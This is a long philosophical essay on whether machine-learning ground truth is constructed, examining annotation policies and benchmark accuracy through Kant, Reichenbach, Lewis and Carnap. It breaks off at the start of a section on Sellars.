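# Ground truth as construction: how interpretive choices shape labelled data and benchmark claims

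## What ground truth is, and the claim that it is constructed

In machine learning, ground truth means the labels or reference outputs that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. For a tumour detector, these may be outlines that radiologists drew on scans. For a speech recogniser, they are transcripts that people typed while listening, and for a chatbot tested on exam questions, they are the answer key. Some researchers in computer science and the social study of science think that people construct ground truth, under rules and for purposes that they settle before anyone records a label, although the term suggests simple observation. Some versions of this claim are hard to dispute, and one is radical. What "95% accurate" means depends on which version the evidence supports.

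### Labels, annotators and scores

Supervised learning builds a program, called a model, from examples instead of hand-written rules. Suppose a team wants software that can tell whether a photograph contains a dog. The team collects a few thousand photographs and pays people, called annotators, to label each one "dog" or "no dog". It then splits the labelled photographs into a training set and a test set. A learning procedure compares the model's guess for each training photograph with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the two agree more often. The team then runs the model on the test set, which was not used in training, and measures its accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the model's output matches the label. A test set that many teams use to compare their models is a benchmark.

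Other scores combine the counts differently but depend just as much on the labels. Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, gives the example of a detector that finds 30 of the 48 targets people had marked and raises 12 false alarms. Its recall, the share of targets it found, is 30/48, or about 0.62. Its precision, the share of its detections that were targets, is 30/42, or about 0.71. If the annotators had marked different things, both numbers would change even if the detector stayed the same. Most generative AI learns largely from unlabelled data, but its builders still need target outputs to evaluate it, as Jaton points out in a short magazine essay, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*.

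An annotation policy is the set of rules for which features of an input count and how to record them. Even labelling dogs requires one, because annotators may come across a china figurine of a dog, a wolf, or a tail leaving the frame. Some of the rules are in written guidelines, and the rest are tacit. If the guidelines don't mention figurines, each annotator will still either label them as dogs or not.

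A labelling policy can affect results while being nearly invisible. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used data set that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its labels come from a field guide, and the compiler cautiously labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. Nobody recorded which ones they were, so a model that calls one of them edible is marked wrong even if the mushroom is safe to eat.

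Because annotators differ, teams often have several of them label each input and merge the answers, usually by majority vote. If two annotators answer "dog" and one answers "no dog", the data set records only "dog". ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that became a standard test in computer vision, used some 49,000 workers in 167 countries to judge whether a given concept appeared in an image. Its makers kept the images on which enough workers agreed. A split vote may mean that one annotator made a mistake, that the policy had a gap, or that people were following different tacit policies, but the merged label is the same in each case.

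### A term from aerial reconnaissance

The history of the term explains some of its authority. *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traces it through dictionaries and archives. The Oxford English Dictionary's oldest example is a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth, possibly after the German *Grundwahrheit*. The technical sense belongs to remote sensing, the measurement of the earth from aircraft and satellites. The earliest technical uses Woodhouse could find are in CIA papers on aerial reconnaissance from the first weeks of 1964. One paper defines the term in a footnote, while another, a month older, uses it as though readers already knew it. A third lists what it covered: hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, flash photographs of the target, airport logs, and an analysis of every exposed material in the area. People at the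 target recorded what was there so that analysts could check what the sensor had recorded from above.

As early as 1972, Roger Hoffer noted in a NASA report that the term "ground truth" had fallen into disfavour, partly because mistakes in collection had sometimes made the "ground truth" false. He suggested "surface observations" instead, but it did not catch on. Woodhouse counted about 6,088 remote sensing articles since 1965 with "ground truth" in the title, abstract or keywords, and another 27,348 in other disciplines, of which 22,302 were in computer science and engineering.

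The term no longer implies observation on the ground. *Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil-Fournier and Parikka, 2020) describes ground truth in machine learning as the set of given outcomes, "obtained by any means", with which developers compare a model's outputs. The contrast is now between expected and produced values rather than between a near observer and a distant one. Even in satellite mapping, training labels often come from a person drawing outlines on a sharper image, according to *Accounting for training data error in machine learning applied to Earth observations* (Elmes and colleagues, 2020). *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) notes that analysts still typically assume their reference data to be perfect, and that this assumption is rarely valid.

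Researchers now use the term "ground truth" in different ways. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) found that some use it for the best available measure of something outside the data, while others use it for whatever labels the data was given, even though the labeller may be a model. Another group rejects the idea of a single correct label and trains models on the annotators' disagreements. Many machine learning researchers say the field should drop the term.

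Woodhouse agrees, but his reasons are not constructivist. One of his examples is albedo, the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. Weather stations on the Greenland ice sheet measure it over a patch of at most 346 square metres, while one satellite pixel covers about 214,000. Ryan and colleagues used a camera drone to compare the two and found that the stations overestimated the albedo of the larger area by up to 10%. Scientists had often blamed such gaps on the satellite because they treated the station reading as "ground truth". Woodhouse objects that using the term means assuming in advance which instrument comes closest to the actual albedo, and he would rather say "reference measurement" or "best available measurement". He still accepts that the ice has an albedo, so rejecting the term is compatible with conventional realism.

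### Who says it is constructed

*Beyond Single Ground Truth* (Choi, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) discusses automatic speech recognition, where the ground truth is a human-made transcript. It says such transcripts are "not discovered but constructed", and calls this "a Kantian insight". A verbatim transcript keeps every "um" and false start, a clean one drops them, and a legal one keeps hedges such as "I think" but may tidy a stumble within a word. Professionals use all three, and the paper declines to assume that they all approximate a single true transcription.

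In the other paper, written for ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, Högberg and colleagues argue that no ground truth is a neutral measurement given by nature. They include instrument readings, since someone chose the sensor, where to put it and how often to read it. They most want readers to see the contingency of every data set, that is, how "it could have been otherwise."

They build on Jaton, who followed a group of image-processing researchers and concluded that an algorithm learns to retrieve outputs that people have already designed. The idea had appeared within computer science well before that. In *Benchmarking Without Ground Truth*, Santini (2006) used "strong ground truth" to mean a sorting of images that would be valid regardless of who did the sorting or what the query was. He argued that assuming one in a benchmark was unjustified, because categorising a picture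 requires interpretation and people interpret differently, as when a botanist and a layperson group plants.

### Three strengths of the claim

These authors make claims of different strengths, sometimes within a single paper, so it helps to separate a weak, a middle and a strong claim.

The weak claim is that people produce labels and make choices in doing so. Only this weak claim applies to labelling a wheat field. Someone mapping crops from satellite images has to decide to sort land by crop, then choose which crops to list and which fields to visit. Those choices could have been different. But "this field is wheat" is true or false, and anyone who knows crops and walks into the field will give the same answer. A surveyor with a shorter list might write "cereal", which is less specific but compatible with "wheat". Woodhouse treats this as the one kind of case where "ground truth" is a fair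 description.

The weak claim is easy to accept, though its consequences can be large. In the 1990s the makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers could not process larger ones. Researchers have since trained thousands of classifiers that work only on images of that size, so anyone using them has to shrink new scans to fit. The choice of image size does not cast doubt on whether a given digit is a 7.

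The middle claim is that a label is correct or incorrect only relative to an interpretive framework, meaning the annotation policy and the concepts and purposes behind it, and that more than one framework can be legitimate. Woodhouse, for example, lists seven ways to define the height of a forest canopy. One is the plain average over all trees. Another, Lorey's mean height, gives more weight to trees with thicker trunks. A third averages only the 100 tallest trees per hectare. The results for the same stand can differby several metres, and unlike feet and metres, they can't be converted into one another by a fixed factor. The forest therefore has no single height until someone chooses a definition. Once they do, there is a correct answer, and a forester who misreads the instrument will get it wrong.

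The strong claim is that no fact beyond the framework itself makes a label right or wrong. This is true of a few labels by definition. If the makers of a benchmark define "offensive" as "marked offensive by at least two of our three annotators", the annotators' vote cannot be wrong about what is offensive in that sense. This is the "whatever labellers label" usage that Offenhuber describes. To be true of labels in general, the strong claim must also hold for the wheat and the tumour.

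Choi and colleagues mostly defend the middle claim. They write that accuracy is "a relational property of the system-convention pairing". A few pages later they call it "not a fact but an artifact of convention choice", which sounds like the strong claim. The later statement does not follow from the earlier one, because relations can be facts, such as one town lying north of another.

It is less clear whether Högberg and colleagues make the weak or the strong claim. Their title treats human construction and objective truth as mutually exclusive, but most of their evidence concerns choices and so supports the weak claim. One of their examples even counts against the strong claim. A survey of Mars labelled an impact crater "fresh" only if the image archive held pictures of the spot from both before and after the impact. They note that some fresh craters were therefore probably labelled "not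 fresh". This is a sensible remark, and it presupposes that a crater has an age about which the label can be wrong.

### The argument for the middle claim

The reasoning behind the middle claim fits into four premises.

1. Annotators assign every label under some policy, written or tacit.
2. The input alone does not fix the policy.
3. More than one policy is legitimate.
4. Legitimate policies give different labels to the same input.

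Therefore the input alone does not determine the correct label, and accuracy relates a system, an input and a policy.

If a "tacit policy" is simply whatever led an annotator to choose one label over another, Premise 1 is true almost by definition, so it supports little by itself.

Premise 2 also looks safe. The photograph of the mantelpiece doesn't determine whether china dogs count as dogs. Even if the meaning of the word "dog" settles the question, that meaning comes from how English speakers use the word, so the answer still isn't in the pixels alone.

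The argument depends most on premise 3, which needs an account of legitimacy, since otherwise any eccentric rule would qualify. Choi and colleagues set three conditions for a legitimate transcription convention: professional guidelines or standards must recognise it, it must serve an identifiable purpose, and nobody may have devised it to make a particular system look good or bad. Deleting every third word at random fails because it serves no purpose. One objection is that these conditions favour established conventions, which Choi and colleagues concede that professions may have developed without the people whose speech they record. Another is that a purpose, once stated, may pick out a single best policy. Högberg and colleagues come close to granting this when they discuss two sets of labels for the same Martian terrain, one with 14 classes and one with 5. They say that neither is "the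 right one" unless the context of use is known, which suggests that one of them might be right once it is. Premise 3 is therefore most secure for benchmarks that people use for many purposes or for no stated purpose, as is the case with many public benchmarks.

Premise 4 requires only that the policies give different labels to some inputs. Any defensible policy would label a labrador in a park "dog", and how often policies diverge is an empirical question whose answer varies from task to task. The differing labels also need not contradict each other. A patch of Mars can belong both to one of the 14 classes and to one of the 5. Even "dog" and "no dog" for the china ornament may be answers to different questions, one about animals and the other about animals and their likenesses. Realists consider this important, but it hardly matters for scoring, because a scoring program checks only whether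 two labels match.

The effect on accuracy is simple arithmetic. Write *h*(*x*) for the system's output on input *x*, and *r*ₚ(*x*) for the label that a trained annotator following policy *p* would give it. On a test set of *n* inputs,

accuracy(*h*, *p*) = (number of inputs *x* for which *h*(*x*) = *r*ₚ(*x*)) / *n*

Suppose a system for detecting dogs is tested on 200 photographs, ten of which show only toy, china or painted dogs. It classifies all ten as dogs and makes ten mistakes among the other 190. If only living animals count as dogs, the system has made 20 errors and its accuracy is 90%. If likenesses also count, it has made 10 errors and its accuracy is 95%. A company that reunites owners with lost pets would want the first labelling policy, while the second would probably suit an image search engine. The photographs and the system's outputs are the same under both policies, so a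 reader needs to know which policy was used to interpret either percentage.

Real cases are rarely this simple. The Martian classifier reached 74% accuracy with 14 classes and 92% with 5, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy, because the investigators trained a new model for the second figure and sorting into fewer classes is easier. A proper test keeps the outputs fixed and changes only the reference, as Choi and colleagues did with recordings of people who have aphasia, a language disorder.

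None of this establishes the strong claim. The argument shows that the label *r*ₚ(*x*) depends on the policy *p*, but not that it is independent of the input *x*. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, a policy is a function from audio to text, so the same policy generally gives different transcripts for different recordings. The strong claim needs a fifth premise, roughly that whatever a policy picks out in an input (a pause, a living dog, the height of a tree) has no existence or character apart from the framework that picks it out. This premise is about the world and our knowledge of it. Comparing annotation policies cannot establish it, because every such comparison assumes that the same photograph or recording is there to label twice. The nearest thing to an argument for it in the two 2026 papers is the appeal to Kant.

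## What Kant's theory of concepts and judgement lends to the claim

Choi and colleagues appeal to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) in a single clause, then say that we "actively constitute" speech events "through interpretive frameworks". They cite two of his books. The *Critique of Practical Reason* is about morality and has little bearing on transcription, but the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787) contains a detailed theory of how people classify what they perceive. That theory supports about half of the argument for the middle claim and counts against the strong claim.

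### Perceiving and classifying

In Kant's account, knowledge of objects needs two capacities, sensibility and understanding. Sensibility receives impressions from things and supplies intuitions, Kant's term for direct representations of particular things, such as the sight of this animal on this sofa. Understanding is the capacity to think, and it uses concepts, which are general, so "dog" applies to any number of animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment* describes Kant's concepts as rules for classifying and organising perceptions. Someone who judges "this is a dog" brings a particular thing under such a rule.

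Kant thought that knowledge requires both concepts and what the senses supply, which he called intuitions. Thoughts without content are empty, he wrote, and intuitions without concepts are blind (A51/B75). Someone who has the concept "dog" but perceives nothing cannot find out whether there is a dog on the sofa, and someone who sees the colours and shapes but has no concepts cannot judge whether the thing is a dog.

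Kant scholars disagree about how literally to take "blind". Some think only concepts can organise what the senses deliver, while others think the mind can also organise it without concepts, as animals may do. Their disagreement does not affect labelling. A cat may well see a dog without having the concept "dog", but it cannot label a photograph, because a label is a judgement, and both camps agree that judgements need concepts.

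Kant adds that the combination of many impressions into one thing "can never come to us through the senses". When someone speaks, for example, a microphone records a continuous change in air pressure, often with no silence between words. To write down "I was going", a transcriber has to take three stretches of that sound as separate words, and all three as parts of one utterance.

### Objects that conform to our cognition

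Kant's main aim was to explain how people can know anything about objects before experiencing them, for example that every event has a cause. He thought nobody could explain this by assuming, as philosophers had, that knowledge must conform to its objects. In the preface to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (Bxvi), he proposes trying the opposite assumption, that objects must conform to our cognition. He compares this to Copernicus, who could not explain the motions of the heavens by assuming that the stars revolved around the observer, and so tried assuming that the observer revolved. If people can experience objects only in certain forms, they can know in advance that every object of experience will have those forms.

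For Kant, the forms of sensibility are space and time, and the forms of the understanding are twelve categories, arranged in four groups of three. The categories include unity, plurality, substance and cause. Kant derives the categories from the basic forms of judgement, so that cause, for instance, comes from the form "if this, then that".

The categories are pure concepts, meaning that they contain nothing taken from sensation. "Dog", "tumour" and "um" are empirical concepts, which people form from experience. Kant borrows a distinction from lawyers between the question of fact, which here is how people came to have a concept, and the question of right, which is whether they are entitled to apply it to things. The question of right is usually easy to answer for an empirical concept, since anyone who doubts that "dog" applies to anything can look at a dog. It is harder for a category such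 as "cause", because people see one event follow another but never see that it had to follow.

In brief, Kant answers that either experience makes a concept possible or the concept makes experience possible, and that the categories are concepts of the second kind. Without them, people would have a jumble of perceptions and no experience of objects, so the categories must hold for every object that anyone could experience. He calls this argument a transcendental deduction. It is "transcendental" because it concerns the conditions that make knowledge of objects possible.

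### From the concept to the case

Having a concept differs from being able to apply it. Kant points out that no image could match the concept of a triangle, because the concept covers both right-angled and acute-angled triangles, while any image shows only one sort. He concludes that people use a schema, a general procedure by which the imagination produces figures that fit a concept. His example of an empirical concept is "dog", which gives a rule for tracing the figure of a four-footed animal without limiting the imagination to any dog the person has seen.

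Pure concepts such as causality raise a further problem because nothing people perceive looks like them. A plate, by contrast, looks round and so has something in common with the concept "circle". Kant connects pure concepts to perception through time, since everything people perceive has a place in time. He calls this connection a schema, and this part of his theory is known as the schematism. The schema of cause is succession under a rule, where one thing follows whenever another is present. The schema of substance is something that lasts while its states change.

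Annotators need something like a schema too. A guideline may list "false start" as a category, but a trainee cannot use it until they can pick out a false start by ear. Yet a schema leaves some cases open. A china dog has the figure of a four-footed animal, so tracing the figure won't settle whether to label it "dog". A living dog that has lost a leg doesn't quite fit the description. Kant calls the schematism an art hidden in the depths of the soul and doubts that we will easily discover how it works, so his account offers little help with writing a manual.

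### Why no manual applies itself

Kant's most useful passage for annotation, at A132–134/B171–174, comes just before the schematism. He describes the understanding as the capacity for rules, and the power of judgement as the capacity to tell whether a particular thing falls under a given rule. He argues that logic cannot supply general rules for telling this.

1. To apply a rule, a person must recognise that the case in hand falls under it.
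2. Suppose that recognising this always took a further rule.
3. Applying the further rule would then take another rule, and so on without end.
4. In that case nobody could ever apply a rule.
5. People do apply rules, so at some point they must do so without a further rule.

Kant concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but can't be taught. A doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still blunder, because they can't tell whether the case before them falls under one. Practice on examples sharpens judgement, and Kant calls examples its go-cart, the wheeled frame in which toddlers learned to walk. But he thinks examples also do some harm, since they seldom fit a rule exactly and can get people used to following rules as mere formulas.

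Annotation manuals grow for this reason. Under the legal convention that Choi and colleagues used, a transcriber may tidy a stumble within a word only if the stumble does not bear on meaning or intent. Suppose a witness says "I saw him t– touch the bag". The "t–" may be a stammer, or it may be the start of "take", which would matter in a trial for theft. The supervisor adds a rule: keep the fragment if it could begin a different word. Almost any consonant could, so transcribers keep nearly every fragment, and the next edition limits the rule to words that would change the sense of the testimony. The longer manual settles more cases, and transcribers probably agree more often, but they still have to judge which words would change the sense.

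According to Choi and colleagues, lawyers rather than transcribers determine whether such a disfluency carries meaning in legal practice. Lawyers are better placed to decide, but the decision still requires judgement. They can make it only if they can still see or hear the fragment, because a transcriber who has removed it has already made the decision for them.

One objection is that computers apply rules without any talent for judgement. Machines can take over many steps, including some that once took human judgement, but this does not show that a written rule can determine which cases it applies to. A short program can delete every "um" from a verbatim transcript, and Choi and colleagues suggest producing some transcripts this way, with simple rules that convert a careful verbatim version into the others. This should work well for "um". "Like" is harder, because the program would have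 to delete it from "it was, like, freezing" and keep it in "it looked like rain". In both cases the program also starts from a text, so someone or something has already recognised the words in the recording. A speech recogniser can do that without a written manual, but only after training on examples.

The regress doesn't show that hard cases lack a correct answer. Kant's doctor blunders, which implies that his case had one. The regress also doesn't show how many cases are hard.

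Annotators would call a case hard in two different situations. Sometimes the rule is clear but the case is difficult to make out, as when a transcriber strains to hear whether a faint noise is an "um". Listening again may settle it. Sometimes the case is clear but the manual has no rule for it, as with the first china dog, and looking again will not supply one. In his later *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant calls judgement "determining" when it places a case under a rule already given, and "reflecting" when it starts from the case and looks for a rule. Dunn (2020) argues in *What is orientation in judgment?* that Kant's power of judgement is fundamentally reflective. If so, the china dog case is closer to the centre of Kant's theory than the faint noise.

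### Which premises Kant supports

The argument for the middle claim had four premises, and Kant's theory bears on them unequally.

Kant's theory helps most with the premise that annotators assign every label under some policy. If a label is a judgement and a concept is a rule, even a tacit policy has to be something the annotator can follow or fail to follow, so a slip of the finger on the keyboard would not count as a policy. This gives content to a premise that looked almost empty. Because of the regress, though, the written part of a policy never fully accounts for how annotators apply it.

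Kant also supports the premise that the input alone does not determine the policy, though less strongly than talk of "constituting" speech events suggests. He holds that the senses neither combine nor classify, but his argument that concepts cannot come from experience applies only to pure concepts. People form the concept "dog" from experience, so actual dogs help shape it.

Kant does not support the premise that more than one policy is legitimate. He writes that to present knowledge as a priori, or independent of experience, is to present it as absolutely necessary. He also thought his list of categories was complete, and complained that Aristotle had compiled an earlier list by picking up categories as they occurred to him. Many label sets are compiled in the same way. An annotation policy, by contrast with Kant's categories, belongs to a particular project, and its makers could have adopted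 a different one or may revise it later.

Kant considered and rejected a view slightly closer to the constructivist one, that the categories are only habits of thought that our creator implanted in us and arranged to fit the laws of nature. He replies that he could then no longer say that an effect is necessarily connected with its cause, only that he is so made that he cannot think of them otherwise, which is just what the sceptic wants. A style guide is more contingent than a permanent feature of the human mind, so by this argument it cannot be a category either.

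Choi and colleagues overlook this difference when they write that the conventions encode "different a priori understandings" of which features of speech to preserve. In Kant's sense of "a priori", such understandings could not differ between court reporters and speech therapists. The phrase makes sense only if "a priori" means "settled beforehand", which describes any policy a team adopts before it starts work.

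The remaining premise is that legitimate policies give different labels to the same input. Kant's categories cannot explain why, because verbatim, clean and legal transcribers all apply the same ones. They all treat a recording as the trace of a single event, which a speaker caused and whose parts came in a certain order. Their transcripts differ because they have different purposes and use different empirical concepts, such as "filler" and "hedge".

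### Why the strong claim does not follow

The strong claim needed a fifth premise, that nothing a policy picks out is independent of the framework. Kant can sound as though he accepts this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, Kant's transcendental idealism holds that the objects we experience depend on the mind, and he contrasts these "appearances" with things in themselves, which we cannot know.

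But the word "framework" has changed its meaning here. For Kant, the objects of experience depend on space, time and the categories, which all human beings share and nobody adopts. They do not depend on whether an annotator follows the 2025 or the 2026 guidelines. Even if every physical object were an appearance in Kant's sense, labelling a field of barley "wheat", whether under a policy or through carelessness, would not make it wheat.

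Kant is a realist within experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* calls his view a form of empirical realism because it allows us immediate and certain knowledge of objects in space. It also allows for the ordinary difference between how a thing looks and how it is. A rainbow looks like a coloured band but is a collection of water droplets with certain sizes and positions. Kant's own example of an illusion is the pair of handles that early astronomers ascribed to Saturn, which better telescopes showed to be rings. An annotator who had labelled a drawing of the planet "two handles" would have followed the best opinion of the day and still been wrong about Saturn.

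Kant defines truth as the agreement of a judgement with its object. He denies that any general test for truth works for all objects, but this is no reason to doubt the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes truth in this sense from what Kant calls objective validity. A judgement has objective validity when its parts refer to things that people could experience, so that it can be true or false. A false judgement can have it too. The same distinction applies to labels. Once a policy says that only living animals count, the label "dog" can be right or wrong about the object on the mantelpiece, and which it is depends on the object.

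Scholars still disagree about what transcendental idealism means, and some readings bring Kant closer to the strong claim. The first published review of the *Critique*, by Feder and Garve in 1782, took him to hold that objects in space are only collections of our representations. Kant was furious, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, passages in the first edition lend this reading some support. Even on this reading, Kant would still distinguish true judgements from false ones. Stang (2016) explains in *Supplement to Kant's Transcendental Idealism* that Kant contrasts empirical illusion with cases where our perceptions cohere under a priori laws. Those laws hold for everyone, so a team could not alter them by rewriting its manual. The fifth premise might then be true of the human mind as a whole, but it would still be false of annotation policies, which are what the strong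 claim is about.

### Whether "Kantian" is the right word

The best case for the label rests on a passage where Kant describes how physics became a science. Investigators such as Galileo, he says, stopped following nature like pupils and began to question it, as a judge makes witnesses answer his own questions. Galileo chose to roll balls of a known weight down a slope, but how they rolled was not up to him. An annotation team likewise chooses its question, such as whether a photograph shows a living dog, and then must accept the answer the photograph supports. This is very close to the middle claim, because it treats the framework as what makes a correct answer possible, whereas a cruder constructivism would treat it as a distortion.

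Kant's question of right, what entitles us to use a concept, also applies to labels. He gives "fortune" and "fate" as examples of concepts that people use freely but struggle to justify when challenged. A benchmark's makers might find it equally hard to justify sorting comments into "toxic" and "non-toxic", even if their annotators agree on every comment.

The label is questionable because the paper that uses it doesn't draw on Kant. Choi and colleagues list seven thinkers whose ideas they combine, and Kant is not one of them. They rely on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a twentieth-century German philosopher, for the idea that all understanding starts from prior judgements, and on Hubert Dreyfus, an American critic of artificial intelligence, for the limits of explicit rules. They also credit Dreyfus with a regress about context, in which deciding which context is relevant requires appealing to a wider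 one. Kant's regress about applying rules is closer to what happens with an annotation manual, but they don't mention it. Their choice of sources still suits their conclusion. They aim to show that several conventions are legitimate, and Gadamer allows interpreters to start from different prior judgements, whereas Kant's categories are the same for everyone.

It is therefore fair to call the claim "Kantian" in origin, since Kant argued that the senses alone do not deliver classified facts, but the label is misleading as a description of the argument. Anyone making a properly Kantian argument would have to identify something without which nobody could transcribe speech at all, perhaps the division of sound into units, the order of those units in time, or their attribution to a speaker. They would then have to show that transcribers do not learn this from recordings, yet are entitled to apply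 it to every recording.

If such an argument succeeded, it would establish what all transcription conventions have in common, so it could not show that there are several legitimate ones. Where conventions differ, such as on whether to keep an "um", no particular choice can be a condition of transcribing speech, because other transcribers manage without it. The constructivist needs frameworks that make correct labels possible but that people can choose between. Kant's theory has no place for such frameworks, but later philosophers kept his idea that concepts make knowledge possible and dropped his claim that only one set of concepts could do so.

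## Frameworks that are plural and can be revised

A single photograph is enough to compare the twentieth-century philosophers who thought that people could have different sets of concepts and could change them. Annotators labelling pictures "gun" or "no gun" come to a toy pistol on a kitchen table. Detectives searching a suspect's photographs for illegal weapons would want the label "no gun", which requires a firearms policy that counts only real guns. An airport that bans replicas from the cabin would want "gun", so it needs a lookalike policy that counts replicas too.

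### Principles that physics revised

Kant thought that space was Euclidean and that people could know this before measuring anything. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity described gravity with a non-Euclidean geometry. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, responded in 1920 by separating two ideas that Kant had joined under the name "a priori": that a principle holds for all time, and that it helps to make objects of knowledge possible. He rejected the first and kept the second, a position now known as the relativised a priori. In *Kant, Reichenbach, and the Fate of A Priori Principles*, de Boer (2010) argues that Reichenbach aimed to transform Kant's *Critique* rather than to oppose it.

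Reichenbach thought that physicists need coordinating principles, which link mathematical structures to physical things. An astronomer looking at spots on a photographic plate has to assume some geometry for the space the light crossed before she can work out where the stars are. If every measurement assumes a geometry, it is hard to see how a measurement could count against one. Reichenbach answered that the old and new geometries differ too little to matter over short distances. Astronomers can therefore rely on the old principle that light travels in straight lines inside the telescope, and still use the telescope to find evidence against that principle, because it shows light bending near the sun.

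Labels can also show a problem with the rule used to make them. Suppose a team tells its annotators to write "gun" if the object looks like a gun. They write "gun" for a toy photographed from the side, but "no gun" for the same toy photographed from the front, where an orange plug shows in the barrel. Reichenbach tested coordinating principles by checking whether different ways of measuring a quantity give the same value. The team's rule fails that test if the labels are meant to describe objects, though it may pass if they only describe pictures.

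Reichenbach objected to saving Kant by retreating to a more general principle whenever physics overturns a specific one. He argued that there is always a still more general principle, and that the retreat ends in principles with hardly any content. The annotation policy "Label whatever matters for the purpose" has the same problem, since it is too general for anyone to object to or for an annotator to use.

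Michael Friedman later revived Reichenbach's idea, and *Relativizing the relativized a priori* (Padovani, 2011) argues that the coordinating principles themselves need to be divided into different kinds. Friedman's best-known example is Newton's law of gravitation, which is about accelerations. Until the laws of motion define what counts as unaccelerated motion, no observation can count for or against it. Friedman also wanted to show that scientists can have good reasons for changing such principles, and part of his argument is that the old framework survives within the new one as an approximation. Annotation policies rarely follow one another in this way. The firearms policy is not an improved version of the lookalike policy, and both can stay in use as long as detectives and airports need them.

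*The Relative Necessity of the Kantian A Priori* raises the further problem of how to tell a relativised a priori from mere convention, such as driving on the left. Physicists had strong evidence for changing their geometry, but a team could switch between the two gun policies without learning anything new about toys, so "convention" seems about right for this rule.

### Choosing a definition

In *A Pragmatic Conception of the A Priori*, the American pragmatist Clarence Irving Lewis (1923) argues that the a priori is what people stipulate, and that they could stipulate something else if it suited them better. He thinks philosophers were wrong to look for a priori truths that the mind is forced to accept, because experience is what people have to accept. If experience were different, a definition might become "inconvenient, fantastic, or useless, but it could not be false."

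Lewis thinks people need such stipulations because they can't answer a question from experience until someone has made it definite. He borrows an example from Einstein, who asks how anyone could tell whether lightning struck two places on a railway track at the same time. Einstein suggests putting an observer halfway between the two places, with mirrors that show both, and calling the strikes simultaneous if the observer sees the flashes together. A critic might object that this assumes light takes the same time to reach the observer from each place, which nobody can check without already having a way to compare times. Einstein replies that he is only stipulating what "simultaneous" will mean, not assuming anything about light.

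Even so, Lewis adds, physicists would drop the definition if it caused serious problems, for instance if strike A turned out to be simultaneous with B, and B with C, but not A with C. Stump (2017), in *The pragmatic theory of the a priori*, finds problems in Lewis's use of Einstein but thinks the basic idea still holds once they are corrected.

The question "Is the thing on the table a gun?" also has no answer until someone chooses a test. Lewis holds that even the difference between real and unreal depends on criteria that people bring with them. For example, a mouse that disappears where there is no hole is not a real mouse. The detectives need such a criterion for guns. If a real gun must be able to fire a bullet, the toy doesn't count, but neither does a revolver that has rusted solid. To include the revolver, they could ask instead whether the object was built to fire bullets.

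Stipulations can still be better or worse. According to Lewis, a scientific definition succeeds when the feature it picks out is a clue to other features. Knowing that an object is a firearm helps predict that it can wound people and that it needs a licence. Knowing that it looks like a firearm helps predict how bystanders and security guards will react. No photograph could prove a label for "objects photographed on a Tuesday" false, but the label would be useless because it would help predict almost nothing else about those objects.

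The same freedom lets people hold on to a bad framework. Lewis concedes that a physicist could keep absolute space and time whatever the experiments showed, by insisting that "there must be some error in the experimental findings". Others could not refute him, but could only show that another set of concepts brings more order to the same results. A team that blames careless annotators for every unexpected label protects its policy from refutation in the same way.

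For Lewis, experience also contains an element that is "hard" and independent of our will, so the facts are not up to us. Once the detectives have chosen their criterion, they can't choose whether the toy meets it. This view matches the middle claim in almost every respect and rules out the strong one.

Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, distinguishes more sharply between choosing a framework and using it. People ask an internal question within a framework they have already accepted, and answer it by that framework's rules. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is internal to ordinary talk about things, and people can answer it by looking at the desk. An external question is about the framework as a whole, such as whether the world of things is real. Carnap thinks philosophers have argued about this for centuries without result because they mistake a practical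 question for a theoretical one. They can sensibly ask only whether to adopt a way of speaking, and the answer is a decision, which can't be true or false but can be more or less useful for "the aim for which the language is intended".

Under the firearms policy, "Is this toy a gun?" is an internal question with the answer no. If someone asks "Are toy guns *really* guns?" before anyone has chosen a policy, then on Carnap's view the question can only sensibly mean "Shall we use a label that covers them?" Carnap also recognises an intermediate question, how well a way of speaking would work, which he says is factual and a matter of degree. An airport could measure how many real weapons its scanner misses under each policy and how often it stops a passenger over a toy. Those figures would help the airport choose a policy, but they wouldn't make either policy true.

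Carnap's frameworks are much broader than annotation policies. His examples are the systems of things, numbers and propositions, each of which introduces a general term for a new kind of entity and variables that range over that kind. Both gun policies are about ordinary physical objects, so on his account they probably belong to one framework. Scholars disagree about what a framework is. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's proposal that a framework is a natural language such as English. On that view, the two teams certainly share one.

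*Carnap's Metaontology* points out that it is unclear what relativity to a framework means, and distinguishes two readings. For a relativist, the same claim can be true in one framework and false in another. For a language pluralist, the same words can express different claims in different languages. Pluralism is enough to explain the toy gun case. "Gun" is short for "firearm" in one policy and for "firearm or imitation" in the other, so no single claim about the toy is true for the detectives and false for the airport.

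The philosopher W. V. Quine denied that there is a sharp boundary between accepting a language and accepting a claim made in it. Many philosophers think he refuted Carnap, although Bird (2003) argues in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that Carnap's main points survive. Suppose a team learns that people can convert some replicas to fire live rounds, and starts labelling those replicas "gun". It would be hard to say whether the team has changed what "gun" means or discovered something about replicas. But a practical boundary is enough for annotation. If the team numbers each version of its guidelines and records which version the annotators used, anyone can see which decisions came before a label.

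### Why there are no raw labels

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave an influential argument against "the Given", meaning something that people know simply by having it before them, without needing to know anything else, and that supports all their other knowledge. A team relies on this idea if it tries to avoid choosing a policy by telling annotators to forget the guidelines and just write down what they see. Many empiricists had thought that sensations, such as seeing a red patch, were Given in this sense. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, lectures he gave in 1956, Sellars shows that they were committed to three claims that can't all be true.

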